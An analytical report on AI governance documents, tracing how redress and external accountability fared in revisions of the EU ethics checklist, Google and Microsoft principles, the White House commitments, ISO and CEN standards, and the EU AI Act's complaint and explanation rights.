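Redress thus lost more than the environmental and social commitments did, while auditability gained. The two versions don't show that redress weakened earlier than the other commitments, because the group made all these changes in one revision. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* says that neither the guidelines nor the checklist creates legal rights or obligations towards third parties. The stakes were therefore low, especially as organisations could pick the questions they found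 relevant. The July 2020 revision removed a prompt for organisations to offer an enforceable right, but it didn't take such a right away from anyone.

### Reasons given after the pilot

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and involved more than 350 stakeholders. They could fill in a survey, share their practices through an online forum or, if selected, give an in-depth interview. The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained its changes on the checklist's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted a shorter, more coherent list with fewer overlaps, fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and a clear line between legal obligations and recommendations. It gave no reason specific to redress.

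Some of these aims could account for the losses. The 2019 redress question relied on the word "adequate", which is open to interpretation. Liability rules bind a company whether or not a checklist mentions them, so an editor separating law from advice might cut that question, which would fit the view that remedies belong to the law. But brevity can't be the whole reason, because the group added several more questions on work and society.

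The self-interest explanation has some circumstantial support. Companies made up the largest bloc in the expert group, and the group's fifty in-depth interviews were with selected companies, so a company that disliked promising redress could have objected. However, a company worried about outside scrutiny should also have resisted the wider audit question, and if any did, they failed to stop it. Perhaps companies saw little danger in being *auditable*, since they would still decide whether to allow an audit.

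That distinction also supports the format explanation, since a development team can make a system auditable without outside help. But if that explanation were right, consultation should have weakened about as much as redress, and it did not. The final list includes questions about consulting workers' representatives and asking affected communities what fairness should mean. Neither explanation, then, fully accounts for what happened to redress in this revision. The two published versions do not show who proposed the change, though minutes or internal drafts might.

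### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google's revision is easier to attribute because the company wrote both versions. Its 2018 text, reproduced in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), has seven objectives and a list of uses the company would not pursue. Under the fourth objective, "Be accountable to people", Google promised "appropriate opportunities" for feedback, explanations and appeal. In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The word "accountable" does not appear in the new text.

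| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |
| Control of the system | Human direction and control | Human oversight and due diligence |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Fairness | Avoiding unjust impacts, with sensitive characteristics named | Avoiding unfair bias |
| Safety | Testing, and monitoring after release | Testing, monitoring and safeguards |
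| Excluded uses | Four, including weapons and unlawful surveillance | None listed |

The internal duties in the table mostly survived. Google still promises to test, monitor and oversee its systems, and "due diligence" is arguably an addition. Most of the promises that disappeared were ones an outsider could have cited against the company: an appeal, an explanation, a request for consent, or a refusal to build a certain kind of weapon. Google still promises to accept feedback, but it can collect feedback without answering it.

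This pattern fits the self-interest explanation better than the EU case does. The format explanation explains little here, because Google replaced one general statement with another, and "appeal" would have fitted in the second as easily as in the first. But Google also cut notice and consent from its privacy commitments and removed the list of excluded uses entirely. A ban on weapons is a clearer promise than "appropriate opportunities" for an appeal, so by most measures the bans were the larger loss.

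Public criticism also concentrated on them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". In 2018 Google had ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights, and now it promised oversight and diligence to "align with" them. The Center did not mention that the promise of appeal was gone, and a company faces little pressure to keep a promise if its critics don't notice its removal.

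Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published principles and frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. The last reason plausibly bears on weapons, but none of the three explains why Google needed to drop its promise of an appeal. Wider use would seem to make appeals more necessary, and common frameworks could replace Google's promise only if they also offered an appeal.

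The timing suggests that the pledge on weapons may have depended on employee pressure and the political climate, but this is hard to establish because nearly seven years separate the two texts and much else changed at Google in that time. Fortune reports that the 2018 principles, which included the pledge, followed an employee backlash against Google's work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. The revision dropped the pledge weeks after President Trump took office and rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, which left AI companies with fewer obligations. Fortune describes no similar campaign for a right of appeal.

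It is also unclear how much the 2018 promise had done in practice. In its 2023 update, Google said it had more than doubled its reviews of projects against the principles, to over 500. It named three essential practices for generative AI: designing for responsibility, testing with hostile inputs, and giving simple explanations. Appeals were not among them. Individual Google products may still let users appeal, since the company keeps separate policies and terms for them.

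According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the 2025 principles still guide the company's work. The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that archives company policies, shows that the "bold innovation" commitment was still in place on 24 September 2026. Google's report, published in February, also describes an extensive system of internal accountability, with expert reviews before launch, a forum that approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors from the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

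It also says that Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. This resembles the EU revision, which strengthened outside examination while weakening redress. But these evaluators examine what a model might do in general and do not hear people's complaints about decisions made with it.

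### Microsoft's translation of accountability into goals

In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the rules its product teams must follow to put the company's six AI principles into practice. It has 17 goals. Fourteen come with numbered requirements, and the other three refer teams to separate company rules on privacy, security and accessibility. In the post announcing it, Microsoft (2022) explained that such goals break a broad principle like accountability into its "key enablers". The five under accountability are:

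1. an assessment of the system's likely impact;
2. extra oversight of systems that could do significant harm;
3. evidence that the system is fit for its purpose;
4. proper management of data;
5. human oversight and control.

Suppose a Microsoft team wanted to build a tool that scored job applicants. The team would have to complete an impact assessment and get reviewers' approval before development began. If the tool met the company's definition of a sensitive use, the team would report it to the Office of Responsible AI. The team would also document how well the score represented what it was meant to measure, and name the people responsible for overseeing the tool, who would have to understand when and how to override it.

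These duties are demanding, and a company that performed them would probably reject fewer people unfairly. But they are all owed to colleagues or customers. None of the five goals lets the applicant have her score reconsidered or requires an independent audit.

Goals under other principles do more for her. Under transparency, teams must design systems that inform decisions about people so that those people can interpret the results. Under fairness, a team building a hiring tool must try to minimise differences between groups in who gets opportunities, and publish information for customers about any that remain. Under reliability, it must set up a way for the public to submit feedback. She could therefore understand her score and complain about it. The team must decide how to prioritise reports and how quickly to respond, but its duty is to find and fix faults in the system. The Standard's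 goal on "remediation" covers repairing software failures, not compensating the people they harmed.

Microsoft's accountability principle currently reads "People should be accountable for AI systems", and the question attached to it is about oversight that keeps humans in control. The principle does not specify whom those people must answer to, and it never mentioned redress. A Standard that turns it into impact assessments and human control is therefore a fairly faithful translation. The weakness here is in the original principle, so it would be wrong to call the result a broken promise.

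The format explanation also fits the Standard, which is written for product teams, who cannot reverse a customer's hiring decision. But the feedback requirement shows that Microsoft could oblige its teams to give outsiders a way to reach them. It could also have required them to forward complaints to the employer and tell the applicant who had received them. The text alone does not show why it didn't, and a reluctance to take on such duties would also explain the omission.

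Microsoft has since reworked the Standard, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in early September 2026 in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and drew on over 80 employees from more than 30 teams. The new version separates the duties of AI developers from those of deployers and adds safeguards for higher-risk uses.

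The chapter on deployment matters for redress because it covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. If Microsoft screened job applicants with software it had bought, it could order its recruiters to reread an application, which the software's developers could not do. Microsoft's outline of the deployment rules lists reviewing risks, making sure that AI supports human judgement, monitoring feedback and incidents, and informing users, but not an appeal for the people affected. An outline can omit details, but the format explanation would predict an appeal in this chapter.

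### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Whether the companies kept their promises is a separate question from how the promises were worded. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators taken from their original wording. The researchers then searched for evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the evidence was sufficient and 0 if not. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on about 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

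| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The commitment with the lowest average score was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This is mainly an internal duty, so external accountability did not come last. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and about 23 per cent in their detailed results, but the commitment ranks last on either figure. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other.

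Rewards for outside reporters ranked second to last, and eight companies scored zero on them. Public reporting, which is also directed at outsiders, had the second-highest average, but companies reported some things far more often than others. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. That fits the self-interest explanation, although evaluations also cost more to produce than a list of capabilities.

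Adversarial testing allows the most direct comparison between internal and external checks. Companies had promised that both their own staff and independent experts would try to make their models misbehave. Eight of the 16 companies gave sufficient evidence of external testing and seven of internal testing, perhaps because companies are more inclined to publicise a test when a respected outsider carries it out. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

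These scores measure what companies disclosed, but a company could keep a commitment without publishing proof, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. Secrecy about how model weights are protected may even be prudent. The top score, for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and most of them got full marks anyway. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still the highest score for any commitment.

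The study has no result for redress because none of the eight commitments promised any. It also does not compare successive drafts. The White House did change the commitments' scope when eight more companies signed in September 2023. In July the commitments had applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The new wording covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company behind the leaders could no longer treat its next model as exempt. This change strengthened all eight commitments together, so it does not show which was the most fragile.

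The White House also set up no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises, so the commitments lacked a forum in Bovens's sense. Meta, for example, maintained that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations met the commitment on sharing information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

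## What technical standards include and who writes them

A technical standard should leave less room for argument than a voluntary commitment, because its drafters try to word each requirement so that an outsider can check it. Standards are also a better test of the format explanation than checklists are, because a management-system standard prescribes how a whole organisation runs its processes. It therefore applies to executives, who can set up an appeals procedure, as well as to development teams.

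### From proposal to certificate

At ISO, a national standards body or a committee proposes a standard, and the committee's member countries vote on whether to start. Those countries send experts to write the draft. National bodies then vote and comment on it, and may vote again before ISO publishes it. A rejected job applicant who wanted to influence the standard would have to persuade her national body.

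European standards that support an EU law have a longer route, which the European Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman:

1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write standards on listed subjects. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries.
2. A technical committee writes the drafts. Commission officials attend but do not vote.
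3. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, through a national member.
4. The national members vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard legal effect, as a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

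ISO does not issue certificates itself. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, hires a certification body. Auditors check the company's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. They return every year until the certificate expires after three years. This is usually classified as a third-party audit, although the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditors examine how the company manages its AI, so a job applicant cannot tell from a hiring-software vendor's certificate whether her score was fair.

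### Appeals in ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for it. The framework covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Top management assigns responsibility and authority | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about risk |
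| Records | Documents on the management system, and event logs at least while the AI is in use | Documentation of risks, tests and decisions |
| Audit | Internal audits at planned intervals | Regular assessments involving staff who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both |
| Incidents | A plan for telling users | Communication with affected communities as well |
| Complaints | A way for interested parties to report adverse impacts | Feedback processes for users and affected communities |
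| Appeal | No control on appeals | Processes for appealing a system's outcomes |

The complaints requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker than its entry suggests. It comes from an annex of 38 controls, and a company may leave out any of them if it records a justification. A vendor could therefore justify leaving this one out by arguing that applicants should complain to employers instead. If the vendor keeps the control, it must let people report harm, but the control does not require it to reconsider anyone's application.

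NIST mentions appeals twice, once among the ways to measure how well a system works and once in its guidance on monitoring after release. This is evidence against the idea that a document for managers has no room for appeals. It is weaker evidence against the self-interest explanation, because the framework is voluntary, so companies had little reason to fight over its wording.

Part of the difference may come from the template that ISO prescribes for all its management-system standards. The template has clauses on leadership, roles, documents, internal audit and management review, but none on appeals by outsiders. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 therefore inherited most of the standard's provisions on internal accountability, but would have had to add redress itself. However, ISO chose the template and could change it.

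### A standard for handling complaints

ISO 10002, first published in 2004, deals only with complaints. It advises organisations to publicise how to complain, charge nothing, acknowledge each complaint, track it, investigate it and explain the decision. If the complainant rejects the decision, the organisation should tell them about any other internal or external recourse. A companion standard, ISO 10003, covers settling disputes through an outside body.

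So standards can include at least the procedural part of redress. But ISO 10002 is guidance, phrased with "should", for handling complaints about products and services. It excludes employment-related disputes, which may well rule out complaints from job applicants. The organisation that receives the complaint also runs the procedure, so the standard does not prevent the employer control that Edelman found in American grievance procedures.

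ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify management systems, is stricter. It requires a certification body to have an appeals process run by people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision. A company refused a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has a right to a new reviewer. An AI committee could adopt nearly the same rule for rejected applicants, and an auditor could check compliance by comparing the names on the decision and appeal records.

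These examples show that drafters can require notice, a deadline, a reply and a new decision-maker. Standards cannot create courts or award damages, but that limit does not explain why a standard would omit all four of these requirements.

### The European standards for the AI Act

In Europe, much of that explanation lies in what the European Commission requested in May 2023. The request covered ten subjects, according to The European Files. Four concerned how companies manage risk, quality and data, and how conformity with the law is assessed. The other six were the system's record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Complaints and redress were not on the list. The Commission amended the request in 2025 to match the final AI Act, whose Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring software. The Act deals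 with complaints in other articles, so the drafters did not remove a duty that the request had given them.

The Commission's criteria for reviewing draft standards also make it harder to include redress. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the supplier or its competence or resources. A requirement that software log every score would fit this criterion, but a requirement that the supplier employ someone to answer complaints would not. Tests should also be reproducible and objectively verifiable, so a requirement for "adequate redress" would fail, although one for "a written reply within 20 working days" might pass.

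A quality management standard cannot follow the product rule strictly, because its subject is how a company works. That standard, EN 18286, is the first of the AI Act standards to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 and called it a harmonised standard. But publication alone does not give a presumption of conformity. A standards catalogue entry headed *Artificial Intelligence*, which records that the formal vote closed on 11 June, still listed the text as "Not Harmonized".

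CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 instead of relying on the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces the decision to May 2024, when the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The Commission later explained that the two differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management system usually means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a vendor's software wrongly rejects older job applicants and no customer ever finds out, the vendor's business may face little risk, even though the applicants have lost their chance of a job. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals,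 but the Commission's objection suggests that a company can use a definition, as well as a procedure, to turn a duty to others into protection of its own interests.

*Artificial Intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, gives affected people more attention than the international standard's title would suggest, with explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its main clauses cover roles and authorities, supply chains, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. None of its headings mentions complaints, appeals or redress.

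A two-page annex covers consulting people about fundamental rights, with a part on estimating the impact on affected persons. The annex is "informative", meaning it is guidance that a company can ignore and still conform to the standard. Environmental sustainability has a numbered clause in the main text. This placement fits the prediction that consultation would be weakened along with appeals, and it counts against the idea that environmental commitments always do worse, although a heading doesn't show how demanding a clause is.

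The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, is further behind. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finalised a draft with a revised scope in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The standard is meant to support Article 9 of the Act, under which a provider must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, and consider whether its system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The provider must therefore estimate the risks to an applicant, but Article 9 does not give her a way to dispute the estimate.

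Delays have also reduced the opportunities for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that standards could be published without a formal vote after a positive enquiry. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Legislators have meanwhile postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems through the package in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A small group can draft faster, but it is less likely to include consumer groups and unions with only one or two delegates.

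### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021, is writing these standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory had reported two months earlier that companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent.

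The two figures may be compatible, because the same expert could be classified as "independent" in one count and as a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot check, since the committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. Whether consultants have clients in the industry matters a good deal for the self-interest explanation, but the public records don't include this information.

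EU law gives four kinds of interest a recognised place in standardisation, and all four have representatives following JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
- The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.
- ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads a task group on inclusiveness.
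- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work without joining the technical discussions.

Attendance alone does not explain which subjects the standards cover. The least active of the four organisations represents the environment, which has its own clause in the quality-management draft. Redress has no heading, even though experts representing consumers and workers take part. The Commission's choice of subjects may have mattered more than attendance. Small businesses lead a working group, but they also sell AI systems, so their leadership does not mean the group represents rejected applicants.

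Money limits what these groups can do. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standardisation work, of which AI is only a part, and ANEC gets €1.37 million. The groups told evaluators that slow procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise still hold them back. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a central hub to support civil society participation. It also suggested that the Commission write its own rules, called "common specifications", for safety and rights concerns that the standards miss. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write them, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

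The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Both arguments are sound for a test of accuracy but weaker for deciding how much risk to a person's rights is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority on that question.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

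In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned a January 2025 reply in which the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produced or for how they produced it. That position was hard to reconcile with two judgments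 of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor such work in detail, and in 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

The Commission's answer of February 2026 accepted "several key responsibilities", including detailed monitoring and a review of each finished standard. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. On openness it conceded much less:

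- A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes.
- Releasing such papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them expertise the committee needs.

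The third argument is only a partial answer to the complaint. A rule could require experts to declare their employers and clients without excluding anyone. Under the committee's current code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without their consent.

Anjinho was not satisfied either. In April 2026, she pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

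On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make those bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. She made the request public two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

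The campaigners lost on the charge of maladministration but won support on openness. The inquiry also made the Commission explain itself, and the Commission gave a fuller account of its duties than it had given the campaigners. This is a mild form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because an ombudsman cannot order anyone to publish minutes. The inquiry covered only the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and nobody can bring the same complaint against them.

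A change in the law could go further. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had proposed new transparency and accountability requirements for standards bodies, with stronger duties to include civil society. The proposal would also cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

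### External assessment in the EU code of practice

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission organised a voluntary code of practice that developers of these models can sign and follow to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, then the final text on 10 July 2025. The versions show what happened to one form of independent audit under heavy lobbying.

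The first draft included a measure on assessment by independent experts. By the third draft, developers of the most powerful models had to obtain an independent external assessment of the gravest risks, including tests of the model, before putting it on the market. They were exempt if the model was as safe as one already assessed, or if they could not find a suitable assessor. After release, they had to help outside researchers examine the model.

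The final code keeps the duty and both exceptions, but narrows the duty before release. Outsiders now have to test the model, whereas the third draft had them assess its risks more broadly. The duty also moved from its own commitment to an appendix, where it is less prominent but just as binding on signatories, because the commitments refer to the appendix. The code still covers access after release in some detail, including access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

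Industry had wanted more removed from the code. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called the external assessments in the third draft burdensome. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Other large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it, so they evidently found the remaining duty acceptable.

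Civil society groups complained more about other provisions that were weakened or removed. Earlier drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as a risk that developers should assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objected that this made protecting fundamental rights largely optional. Members of the European Parliament who had followed the drafting criticised the late removal of measures on public transparency.

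External assessment therefore became narrower in scope, while discrimination was no longer among the main risks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability always weakens first. It only partly fits the self-interest explanation, because companies should most want to remove duties like outside testing before release, and they did not succeed in removing this one.

The code's copyright chapter also contains a complaints procedure. Signatories must name a contact for copyright holders, accept their complaints electronically and deal with them diligently within a reasonable time. Publishers, record companies and authors' societies had campaigned for such protection, and they have lawyers who can use it. The code has no equivalent for a person harmed by a model's output. Like the appeals process for companies seeking certification, the copyright procedure suggests that drafters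 include redress when the people who would use it are organised and already involved in the drafting.

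## Whether European and British law supply redress

If the drafters of checklists and standards leave remedies to the law, a rejected job applicant should be able to find one there. In *AI Act*, its page explaining the law, the European Commission calls the protection in older laws insufficient. It gives the example of hiring, where it is hard to judge whether an applicant was treated unfairly if nobody can find out why a system reached its decision. Yet the Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave that applicant no rights.

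### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted Act

The April 2021 proposal placed most duties on providers, the companies that develop or sell an AI system, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use one. Its list of high-risk uses, now called Annex III, included hiring software. Providers had to manage risks, keep records and answer to public authorities. The people affected could not complain under the law or demand an explanation. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission made the division-of-labour argument that traceable systems and strong official checks would make redress possible.

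In June 2023 the European Parliament added several individual rights to its negotiating position on the AI Act. The Act adopted in 2024 contains weaker versions of some of them.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | None | The authority must report the outcome | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| Court action against the authority | None | Yes | None in the Act |
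| Explanation of a decision | None | The AI's role, main parameters and input data | The AI's role and main elements of the decision |
| Notice that software is scoring applications | None | From the deployer | From the deployer |

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer group BEUC, says that BEUC successfully campaigned for the right to an explanation.

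The Act provides more accountability to outsiders than the Commission's draft did, but less than Parliament's. Both texts were only proposals, so nobody lost a right they already had. But if accountability always weakened first, three years of negotiation and lobbying should have left less of it than the Commission had proposed, not more.

### Complaints to an authority

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complainant need not have been harmed, so a trade union could complain about an employer's software before it rejected anyone. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products and their suppliers follow the rules.

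The authority owes complainants little. It must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. The article sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate or report back, although national law may. The article also leaves other remedies intact.

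In Bovens's terms, the Act creates a forum that can question and punish companies. But the applicant who complains is closer to an informant than a party to the case, and she receives nothing if the authority fines the vendor. Fines imposed by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the Act, go into the EU budget.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for more systems, including those that form part of the largest online platforms. A new article reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Office to use its powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint. The Office could therefore supervise a candidate-ranking tool built into LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform, while national authorities would still supervise an employer that only used the tool.

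The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only breaches of rules that already apply. A job applicant could complain now about an employer that used software to read her emotions in a video interview, because the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025. She could not yet complain that the provider of a CV-scoring tool had failed to manage the tool's risks.

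She might also have trouble finding the right office. Member states were supposed to designate authorities by August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their official contact points by the summer of 2026. Ireland, Italy, Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania had done so, and three other countries had given names that still needed final approval at home.

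### Explanations from the employer

The right to an explanation is narrower. As the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, it belongs to a person subject to a decision that:

- a deployer took on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
- has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
- has, in that person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

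The applicant uses this right against the employer, not the vendor. It should cover decisions in which a recruiter made the final decision, because the decision only has to be based on the software's output. That matters in hiring, where vendors such as Workday stress that their customers decide. The right does not cover systems used to run critical infrastructure, and national or EU law can create other exceptions. The article also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

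Suppose an employer wrote: "The software compared the skills in your application with the advertisement and rated the match as low. Our recruiter read only applications rated good or strong." This would describe the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant might then notice that the software had missed a qualification, but she would still not know whether it gave lower ratings to older people.

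Article 86 also does not oblige the employer to reconsider, compensate her or reply by a given date. The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover apply to a list of duties that does not include Article 86, so any penalty for ignoring a request depends on national rules.

An explanation can still be the first step towards a remedy. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) tells companies in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that affected people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue. BEUC wants official guidelines to link the right to an explanation with the right to complain, so that a person would first ask for an explanation and then complain to the authority if the answer suggested a breach. It also wants employers and other deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, though the Act requires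 neither this nor the link between the two rights.

### What the 2026 regulation postponed, removed and kept

Legislators changed the high-risk rules before most of them took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The legislators blamed late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

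| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Rules for hiring software and other Annex III uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Complaints and explanations (Articles 85 and 86) | Wording unchanged |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Kept, with less information |
| Equality bodies' access to documents | Kept, but through the market surveillance authority |
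| Staff knowledge of AI | Duty to "ensure" a sufficient level became a duty to "support" its development |
| Prohibited practices | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |

The adopted regulation leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which makes the article unusable for now. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials about its proposal to postpone those rules, explained that no system counts as high-risk until they apply. Article 86 could therefore be in force without "practical effect", because nobody would yet be subject to it. An Austrian guide for the public, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), had told readers that they would have the right from 2 August 2026.

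Some applicants will have to wait longer than December 2027. The Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. The postponement extended this existing exemption to systems that enter the market during the additional 16 months. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a single unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are also covered. As worded, the exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so an employer using an old and unchanged tool could apparently refuse an explanation under Article 86. Vendors update hiring software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend much on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

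The same delay affects the information an applicant would need. The duties to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and to keep its logs for at least six months, also start in December 2027. So does the duty of some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so most private employers will be exempt.

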